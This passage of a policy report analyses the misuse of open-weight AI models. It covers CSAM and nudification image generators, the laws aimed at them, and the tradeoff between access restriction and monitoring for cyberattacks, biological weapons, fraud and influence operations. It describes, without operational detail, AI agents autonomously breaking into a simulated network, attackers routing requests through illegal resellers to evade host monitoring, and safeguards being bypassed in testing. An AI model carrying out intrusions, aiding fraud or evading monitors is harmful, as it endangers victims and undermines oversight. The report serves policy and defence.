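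Under the framework, developers make a holistic decision with no formula for combining the four considerations, so two companies could put the same model in different zones. Z.AI helped write rules that it would apply to itself, and nothing in the framework forces a company to suspend a profitable release. Once the weights are public, moving a model to the red zone cannot recall them, and the response would have to come from others, such as the platforms that host the model.

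The framework's scope is a more serious limitation for CSAM. It covers general-purpose models near the frontier, and its red lines concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation. But an image generator far behind the frontier can be all an offender needs. Treating less capable models lightly makes sense for hacking, where newer models are much more useful, but it would miss the models that have done the most damage with CSAM.

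Other proposals differ mainly in how much proof they require. Casper and colleagues want more research on five kinds of safeguard: data filtering, tamper-resistant training, tests under tampering, staged release and ways to trace a model's origin. An earlier proposal, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), argues that developers should publish advanced weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Taken strictly, that standard might be impossible to meet if Krueger is right about tests. A workable version would have to specify how much effort a safeguard must withstand, and from whom.

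Few developers report enough for outsiders to apply any such standard. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular families of language models released in 2025. The developers of six mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety. Only the developer of gpt-oss reported tests under harmful fine-tuning, and none reported tamper-resistant training or staged release. A company's practice can change quickly, though. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the families whose documentation included none of the five safeguards examined, but the company staged the release of GLM-5.3 a year later.

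Developers of video models report even less. Of the ten that Kamachee and colleagues examined, only three reported any technical step against sexual misuse. Two said they had filtered their data, and the third said it had tested whether its model could produce sexual content. None of the ten reported unlearning, tamper-resistant training or tests under harmful fine-tuning, so a website deciding whether to host one of these models would have little to judge it by.

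## What distribution platforms and the law can still do

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other organizations still control many of the places where people find and run the model. A distribution platform can remove the model's page and files. A cloud company that runs models for customers can watch for abuse and close accounts, and payment companies can refuse to serve a site that profits from abusive models. Governments can punish people for making, supplying, possessing or using abusive models.

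None of these organizations can alter a copy of a model on someone's own computer. Police can seize the computer, but they first have to identify its owner. Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, courts will be able to order people convicted of certain intimate-image offences to delete the photographs and films, but not the models that made them. This power was not yet in force in late August 2026.

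### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Civitai lets people download image models and add-ons, and it also sells image generation on its own servers. It fully controls what paying users generate on the site, but it can only delist the files it offers for download.

Payment companies pushed Civitai to use both powers. It first banned several kinds of sexual content, ended earnings from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for "Buzz", the currency they spend on generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. In the same month, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, citing the payment companies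 and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Users responded by organizing an archive, downloading the models from Civitai and uploading more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The models were still available there when 404 Media published *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The longer such files stay up, the more people can save copies, which removing the files from the platform won't delete. If each of 5,000 models were downloaded once a day, a two-month delay in removing them would add about 300,000 copies.

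Hugging Face might have caught many of these files when they were uploaded if Civitai had shared the hashes of the files it banned. Exact hashes miss altered files, but archivists usually want to keep files unchanged. Without Civitai's advance warning, the archivists would also have had less time, but a sudden ban would have been harsher on creators whose models had innocent uses.

The ban probably hindered casual users more than determined ones. It ended the easiest route, which was to pick a model of a particular woman on Civitai and generate pictures of her there. Someone who finds the same file on Hugging Face still has to run it or find a service that will. This fits Kamachee and colleagues' argument that friction reduces abuse without ending it. But 404 Media counted files, not the people using them, so the figure of 5,000 does not measure how much abuse moved and how much stopped.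 A better test would compare the number of new fake images of the same people before and after the ban.

Payment companies can act faster than a legislature, and a business that depends on card payments can hardly ignore them. But they are accountable to almost nobody for what they suppress. Their demands led Civitai to ban fetish content involving nappies and bodily fluids along with more harmful material, and adults who made lawful fictional images could not appeal to a court.

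Distribution platforms and payment companies have less influence over the groups that share models for making CSAM. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an anonymous webpage with links to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Some offenders sell such models at a large profit, and those payments can be traced, but offenders who give them away receive no payments to block.

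### Britain's offences on image generators

The Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The term covers any program, electronic file or service "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them, so it can include an add-on file as well as a complete model. Drawings and other non-photographic images count in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but the Scottish version of the offence covers only photographs and images that look like photographs.

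Making or possessing the images was already illegal in Britain. The new offence would let police act against someone who has a model built for abuse, even if they find no images. This matters because people who run models locally may delete what they make.

The offence was not in force by late August 2026, because section 72 takes effect only when the Home Secretary or another secretary of state sets a date. Powell's *MOJ circular* lists other offences from the Act that the Ministry of Justice had announced as in force by 9 November, but not this one. The list covers only a few sections, so it is not conclusive, but nothing in it suggests that prosecutors can use the offence yet.

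Even once in force, the offence would not cover many of the models that offenders use. The government says it will not criminalize AI developers and is targeting people who optimize models for abuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was not made for that purpose, and neither were most of the versions that hobbyists trained on adult pornography. A website that supplies one of these models probably commits no crime, even though a person who uses it to make CSAM does. A broader offence could cover those websites, but it might also punish people who supply ordinary image tools.

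Section 99, in force since 29 June 2026, bans making or supplying tools for creating fake intimate images of adults, but not possessing them. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Prosecutors can succeed without proving what the supplier privately intended, if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would consider that the supplier was providing the tool for this use. An app advertised with before-and-after pictures of undressed women would easily meet that test. In October 2026, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on applying the offence.

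A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images without consent. This gives a host a reason to monitor requests and repair its filters. An open-weight developer would find the defence harder to use, because a court might ask whether a filter that users can switch off was a reasonable step. However, a supplier needs the defence only if its product already looks like a tool for making such images.

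Both offences exempt a website that stores a file for a user without knowing what it is, provided the site removes the file promptly once it knows. A platform must therefore act on a complaint from a victim or a journalist, but it has no duty to search. Inspecting uploads carefully adds work and legal risk, which a platform can avoid by never looking, because it is protected as long as it doesn't know what the files are. The offences also don't define "promptly", so it is unclear whether a platform could take a day or a month to remove 5,000 reported models.

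Other British rules put more pressure on platforms to look for abusive images. Since 29 June, the Act has required the social media and search services it covers to run systems for taking down reported intimate images within 48 hours, along with copies they identify. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced further rules on 16 November, under which platforms must remove users as soon as they share CSAM and pornography sites must use technology to clean up their content. These duties concern images and the people who share them, whereas a model file can produce thousands of images without containing any.

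### Why testing a safeguard can be a crime

OpenAI cannot lawfully test its image generator in the United States by asking it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers in Britain have faced the same problem, because a tester who gets past a safeguard creates an illegal image. According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), British law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce CSAM or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did, so they could not tell when safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

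The problem gets worse when a developer needs stronger evidence. If a safeguard blocks all n independent attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on attempts of that kind is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the true rate were 0.5%, those 3,000 attempts would produce about 15 illegal images.

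An update can weaken a safeguard that used to work, so a careful host would repeat the test after each update. With monthly updates, this would require 36,000 attempts a year. A host that cannot test lawfully has to release its repair and watch for misuse, which leaves users to discover whether the repair works. An open-weight developer is worse off, because it cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded if the safeguard turns out to be weak.

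Section 111 of the Act lets the government make regulations giving authorized testers a defence to the relevant crimes, including possession of an image generator built for abuse. The defence can cover testing what an ordinary model might produce as well as investigating suspected abuse tools. It also extends to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* says AI companies and child-safety charities could become authorized testers, and the memorandum adds government officials. The government may set conditions, charge fees and suspend or withdraw an authorization. It may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. These controls are needed because a careless tester could leak the material, and a dishonest one could use the authorization as cover.

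The power to make these regulations began on 29 June 2026, but both houses of Parliament have to approve them, and each tester then needs an authorization. Until then, an engineer who starts testing could still face prosecution, even though the Act has passed.

The government argued in the House of Lords that the defence would help companies find weaknesses and design out harmful outputs (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Testers could also look for uneven protection, since a safeguard that looks adequate on average might be failing for the youngest children. OpenAI's classifier does less well on images of this group, and DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) reports that AI images showing children aged two or under rose from 5 in 2024 to 92 in 2025.

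Section 111 permits testing but does not require it. A developer that would rather not know the results can carry on without testing, and a hobbyist who adapts models at home is unlikely to apply for authorization. The defence also does not apply under other countries' laws. An American company could send its model to an authorized charity in London for testing, but its own engineers in California would still have to obey American law.

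### European and American rules

The European Union has added sexual deepfakes to the practices its AI Act prohibits. The ban covers "nudification" systems and AI-generated CSAM, and began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices. However, the Act treats a set of weights as a model, which becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as an interface. The ban therefore applies more clearly to the maker of a nudify app than to the developer whose weights the app uses.

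Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to require a provider of a general-purpose model to reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is poorly suited to CSAM because the Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A small image generator can fall below that threshold and still be dangerous to children.

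In February 2024 the Commission also proposed to recast the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse so that it clearly covers AI-made material. The European Parliament's position of June 2025 would go further and make it a crime to use AI systems designed or adapted mainly for such abuse. No one can be punished under a directive until a member state has written it into national criminal law, which usually takes years.

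American federal law punishes people who produce or distribute CSAM, including many AI-made images, but has no equivalent of Britain's offence on image generators. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not require anyone to remove the model that produced them.

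Some states have begun to fill the gap. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A supplier might escape this by adding a harmless feature and claiming a second purpose. A California law that took effect the same month lets victims sue companies that knowingly keep providing services to deepfake pornography sites. This gives hosting and payment companies a legal reason to withdraw their services, as Civitai's card processor did by choice.

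Punishing possession is harder in the United States than in Britain. In February 2025, in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images of children. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. The ruling concerned images that did not show real children, so it does not protect someone who makes sexual images of a classmate. But if the constitution protects a person who keeps obscene AI-made images that show no real child at home, a law against keeping a model that could make them would probably face a similar challenge.

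### What each rule makes people do

| Rule | When it began | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence on CSAM generators | Not in force by late August 2026 | Restricts access, pushes platforms to delist, punishes makers and holders |
| UK offence on nudification tools | June 2026 | Restricts access and rewards monitoring and updates |
| UK 48-hour rule | June 2026 | Forces removal of images, not models |
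| UK platform rules on CSAM | Announced November 2026 | Require monitoring and the exclusion of offenders |
| UK testing power | June 2026, but needs regulations | Permits testing before release and after updates |
| EU nudification ban | December 2026 | Restricts access |
| EU power over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Can require updates, restricted access or withdrawal |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2025; removal duty May 2026 | Punishes people who publish images and forces removal of images |
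| Texas ban on systems built for abuse | January 2026 | Restricts access |
| California law on deepfake services | January 2026 | Pushes suppliers to stop serving abusive sites |

Of these rules, only the British offence on CSAM generators would punish someone for keeping a model without sharing it. It would rely on deterrence, but an owner may reasonably expect that nobody will ever check. The duties to monitor and update fall on companies that run a service, because only they can carry them out.

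### Whether a withdrawal order can bind an open-weight developer

For AI systems, the AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it, though people often call both withdrawal. An open-weight developer can comply with a withdrawal order by deleting its own download page, asking platforms to remove copies and telling the businesses it knows to stop using the model, but it cannot recall the copies that people already hold.

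Stopping supply can still be worthwhile, even though it doesn't affect copies people already have. Suppose 100,000 people download a model in its first three months, and another 10,000 would do so in each later month. If an order at the end of the third month prevents 80% of later downloads, 124,000 people will have the model a year later instead of 220,000, a reduction of 44%. If archivists put the files back online and the order prevents only 20%, the reduction is 11%. If the order came a year later and still prevented 80%, 28% fewer people would have the model after another year than if there had been no order.

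Supporters of binding rules can also point out that much abuse involves businesses. A company that sells a nudify app needs a server, a payment account and customers who can find it, and a regulator can reach all of these even if the model's weights have been widely copied. An order against the model would make it harder for such a company to claim ignorance.

Open-weight developers can fairly object to any rule that demands results they cannot deliver. If the law fined a developer because copies of a withdrawn model remained in circulation, nobody could safely publish weights, and the rule would amount to a ban on open models. Legislators might want such a ban for some models, but they should debate it openly, including its harm to research and competition, rather than impose it through a duty presented as product safety. Small developers would suffer most, since a minimum penalty or a long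 legal case could ruin a volunteer project but not a large company.

The reply is that being unable to recall something dangerous is a reason to take more care before selling it. A carmaker that could never recall its cars would have to test them more thoroughly. Likewise, a developer that might have to withdraw a model could release it in stages and publish the weights only when it is confident that no withdrawal order will follow. The threat of an order would then have most of its effect before release, by leading developers to restrict access.

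Enforcement also depends on where the developer is. The EU can fine a company that does business in Europe, but it has little influence over an anonymous group that publishes weights from elsewhere. Britain's offence on CSAM generators covers acts abroad only if the person or organization has a legal tie to the UK. It covers UK nationals and organizations formed under UK law. It covers UK residents, and people who later become nationals or residents, only if what they did was also a crime where they did it. Regulators can still order local platforms and app makers to stop supplying a foreign model, but users may be able to download it from a site in another country.

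A workable rule would require steps the developer can take, such as ending its own distribution within a day, sending platforms the hashes of the withdrawn files, offering a safer version and warning known business users. The developer should contact the platforms before announcing the withdrawal, so that they can block new uploads before archivists start copying the files.

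## How the balance differs for cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and influence operations

Withdrawing a model reduces harm only if the model was adding to it. There is little doubt that image generators added to the harm from CSAM, because they changed both how much material people make and who can make it. For other kinds of misuse, people disagree about how much a model adds to what criminals could already do. Kapoor and colleagues call this addition marginal risk and propose a way to assess it.

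### Six steps for judging marginal risk

The framework borrows from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what people would do with the model, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
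4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those risks and defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The result depends heavily on what the analyst compares the model with. An open language model that explains a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it equally well. The analyst can also compare an open model with a hosted one, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. An open image generator would look much riskier compared with DALL-E 2 than with Grok as it was in January 2026.

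Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps. Only the CSAM study, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, completed all six. The studies of tailored phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams and NCII each left at least one step incomplete. None of these could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong.

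Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. In the first, an attacker uses a model to search software for flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, and in early 2024 there was no evidence that any attacker had succeeded in doing it with an open model. Defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk to be low.

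The other case was non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), where Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. Older techniques had already produced such images in bulk, including more than 100,000 from one bot on the messaging service Telegram, but people without skill can use an open model that somebody else has adapted to depict a particular woman. Many open image models run on a laptop or phone, so they considered it unrealistic to stop the models spreading. They thought that acting against the adapted versions and the images was feasible and justified.

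The verdict on NCII has held up well, but the one on cybersecurity is out of date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use software designed for security testers that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. They run it on cheap open models, or on hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. AI makes the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC says that they exploit old weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks.

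The low verdict also assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and would invest in using them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an agent loose on somebody else's network and accept that it will break things, but a hospital can hardly do that with its own. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption openly, as their sixth step requires, so it is easy to see what has changed.

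### Five questions

The right response to misuse depends on both how much harm the model adds (its marginal risk) and the kind of misuse. Five questions help in choosing between access restriction and post-release control.

Restricting access matters more when a single successful misuse could cause a disaster, because banning the user afterwards achieves little. If a model's host can recognize misuse from a single output, it can check each request. Otherwise, it needs the account's history or knowledge of who the user is. Both restriction and monitoring provide less protection if people can get equivalent tools elsewhere. Delaying access is valuable if defenders can use the time. Monitoring deters people only if they fear being identified.

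| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Fraud | Influence operations | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is one success enough for a disaster? | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | No, but every image does harm |
| Can a host recognize misuse from one output? | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |
| Do equivalent tools exist? | Not for the newest abilities | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, for still images |
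| Does a delay help defenders? | Yes, if users install repairs | Slowly | Little | Little, except before a vote | Little |
| Does the user fear being identified? | Criminals do, states less so | Individuals do, states less so | Depends on the country | States fear exposure | Many do |

### What the newest models add to cyberattacks

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) provides some evidence on cyberattacks. It describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier test, but it planted none in Zero Energy and gave the network stronger defences. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

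| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network under the same conditions. At the median cost per attempt, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. The institute had expected models to take much longer to solve the network. A British minister said nobody expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

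Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. However, the institute regards the results as a minimum, because the models did original security research that it had not seen in earlier tests.

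OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the test measured the ability OpenAI is trying to control, not how well the safeguards work. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to vetted security users. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed completely, which suggests that someone limited to that model would lack much of this ability. The institute has not yet tried other companies' models on Zero Energy, so a rival may already have a model that can solve it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a downloadable equivalent would arrive between about March and June 2027.

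### Why early access for defenders can be worth more than lasting restriction

Restricting a model protects people only until attackers get an equivalent one, whereas a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever model they use later. Suppose a new model could find 1,000 exploitable flaws and attackers will have an equivalent in six months. If the developer gives nobody access, attackers will find all 1,000 flaws once they have their own model. If defenders get the model immediately and repair 100 flaws a month, attackers will find only 400. But if defenders repair only eight a month, their head start will achieve very little, because 952 flaws will remain.

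Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, began with about 50 organizations (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and lists what it finds in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November 2026, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In the preceding eight weeks, the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, or roughly eight fixes a month.

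VulnCheck, a security company, calls this a staggering failure, but the ledger understates the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is still too wide for missing entries to explain fully.

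The bottleneck is the people who must check and repair the flaws. By October 2026 Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Volunteers who maintain the software then have to judge each report and write a repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

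AI cannot yet reliably replace the people who write security patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models, with the looser safeguards that vetted defenders get, to fix six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved, and some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the models would probably do better on routine ones.

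Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Google's researchers say this explains more of the year's rise in exploitation than newly discovered flaws do (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In one case, a security company's AI agent found a serious flaw in a remote-access product. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of the public announcement, and five more joined within a week. Early access is therefore most useful when the people who run the software receive and install the repair before the announcement.

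So far, the increase in discovered flaws has not led to an equal increase in attacks. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new catalogued flaws that year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another tracker's count, and attackers still exploited about 1.4% of them, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A steady percentage still means more exploited flaws, because 1.4% of the 2025 total is about 670 and 1.4% of the 2026 total is about 1,400. Google, which uses a much narrower definition, counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025.

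VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of Anthropic's 442 flaws, while the general rate would predict six. Early access may have given defenders time to repair the flaws before attackers learned of them. Or the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, which is VulnCheck's interpretation. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

British officials' statements seem to conflict. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, officials warned of a surge in discoveries, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true if criminals who used to work by hand are switching to AI. In that case, the rise in AI-assisted attacks overstates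 how much harm AI has added.

### Why lawful and criminal requests look alike

An administrator testing the security of a company's server and a thief trying to rob the company both ask a model to find a way in, perhaps in the same words. Only the administrator has the server owner's permission, but the request contains no proof of it. Kapoor and colleagues raised this in 2024 as a reason to doubt that hosts could reliably identify misuse, even though hosts can see every request.

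Vetting supplies some of the missing information. If a customer is approved to test only three banks' networks, an attack on a fourth stands out. Access restriction and monitoring therefore strengthen each other more in cybersecurity than for CSAM, where a picture can be illegal regardless of who asked for it.

Illegal resellers weaken this arrangement because the host sees one customer where there may be hundreds. The host can still close a reseller's account, which cuts off everyone using it until the reseller opens a new one. A host cannot cut off attackers who run open models, and the best place to detect them is the victim's network. The NCSC says current AI attack tools are easy to detect, though later ones may not be.

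Attackers also differ in how much they fear being identified. A criminal may worry about arrest, while a hacker who works for a government and stays in that country is usually safe from it. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the attack software that currently worries the NCSC most.

### Biological weapons

A fraudster needs many victims and may make thousands of requests, whereas someone making a biological weapon needs to succeed only once. A disease that spreads between people could kill far from where it was released. Closing the account after an attack would not save anyone, and even before an attack, a host cannot take back an explanation the user has already read.

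A monitor also has fewer chances to detect misuse. The detector that had an 88% chance of flagging someone over 20 attempts would have only a 41% chance over five. This is the main argument for relying more on restriction before use, either by vetting who gets access to the riskiest abilities or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

Monitoring could still help during preparation, because laboratory work takes weeks or months and a flag on an early request might reach the police in time. Some requests are easy to recognize as dangerous, but many look like ordinary work on vaccines, which is why Anthropic's first biology filters for Fable stopped so many harmless questions.

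How much harm restriction would prevent depends on how much models help people cause it. The best public experiment on this is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

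The researchers decided in advance to count how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it to 2.6 times the level without AI.

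Some of the other results suggest that AI helped modestly. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner, and they tended to get further through the steps of every task. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers when people asked which DNA sequences and materials to use. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

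The trial is good evidence against the claim that any novice with a mid-2025 chatbot could make a virus. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes, or about groups who share the work. The models tested are also well over a year old, and the trial cannot measure what newer models add.

Companies' own judgements are more recent but less direct. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, treats the model as reaching the company's lower threshold, which concerns help with existing weapons. In November Anthropic judged that its stronger model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic sets the thresholds and also decides whether its models have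 crossed them. Nobody has published a trial like Hong's with a 2026 model, so the case for restriction rests mostly on how much harm a single successful attack would do.

Delay gives defenders time to prepare for biological attacks, but those preparations are slow. Software companies can send out a repair overnight, while a vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks can take years. It would be faster for companies that make DNA to order to check more carefully what they are making and for whom. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that it may be better to intervene at steps like this, which come after someone has the information, because access to information may never have been the main obstacle to making a weapon.

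### Fraud

The harm from fraud, by contrast, builds up gradually. One scam message usually earns nothing, so a fraudster has to send many or spend weeks talking to each victim. That gives whoever hosts the model time to notice a pattern and interrupt it.

Bans can make fraud unprofitable even if the police never catch anyone. Suppose a fraudster sends n messages before losing an account, each has a chance s of producing a victim, each victim loses an amount g, and a new account costs c. The fraud stops paying when

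n × s × g < c

If one fraudulent message in 10,000 succeeds and the average victim loses $1,000, an account that lasts for 50,000 messages earns the fraudster $5,000 on average, and a $20 replacement account is a trivial expense. If the host closes the account after 100 messages, the fraudster earns only $10 on average, which doesn't cover the replacement. Identity checks, a mild access restriction, make each ban more effective by raising the price of a replacement account.

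Monitoring works against fraud only if the fraudster needs the model for every message. Someone who asks once for a convincing letter from a bank and sends it to a million people leaves a single innocent-looking request in the log. Spam filters are the better defence in that case, and as Kapoor and colleagues point out, they can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. Monitoring is more likely to catch romance scams because they require long conversations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped romance scammers write emotionally convincing messages and advertised Claude as one of its models. Cutting off a bot like that affects all of its users at once, though its operator can connect it to another model.

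Restricting access to the newest models does little to prevent fraud, because small models that anyone can download can already write persuasive messages. It would also turn away potential victims who use the models to check for scams. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because it relies on OpenAI's own view of its traffic, but users like a pensioner asking about a strange text message are plainly common.

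Fraudsters in countries that seldom prosecute them have little reason to fear that a host will learn their names, but they may still fear losing a paid account or having a bank freeze their money.

### Influence operations

In an influence operation, a government or other group secretly tries to change public opinion, often through false accounts on social media. A single post is rarely recognizable as misuse, because an angry paragraph about immigration could come from a voter, who has every right to write it, or from an intelligence agency.

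A model's host can see that one customer is writing posts for fifty accounts, which may look unrelated to the social media platform where the posts appear. The host loses this advantage if the operator uses a downloaded model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and hacking as well as influence operations. It found that most were adding AI to old methods to work faster. The count shows that monitoring finds some operations, but not how many it misses or whether the operators stopped.

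For influence operations, the substitutes for a restricted model are at least as good as they are for fraud. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far conversations with 19 language models changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and brought a small open model, with 8 billion weights, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Restricting access to GPT-4o would therefore have denied a propagandist very little. However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot. An operation on social media must first get people's attention, and may fail to do so even with a persuasive model.

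Delaying a model's release generally does little against influence operations, because the public has no equivalent of a software patch against propaganda. A delay may matter just before an election, when three weeks could be enough to keep a new tool for imitating a candidate's voice from being used before the vote. Operators who work for a state rarely fear arrest, but they fear exposure, because a covert campaign is much less effective once people know who is behind it. A host that publishes what it finds can therefore damage an operation more than one that only closes the account.

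### Where each source of safety can help

In the table, "measured" means that somebody has collected data on the point, and "argued" means that the entry is based on reasoning about how the misuse works. Nobody has measured how much harm either approach prevents overall, after allowing for misuse that moves elsewhere.

| Misuse | Access restriction | Post-release control |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Large for the newest abilities (gap between models measured), but for months rather than years (lag measured) | Moderate, because intent is hard to judge from a request (argued) |
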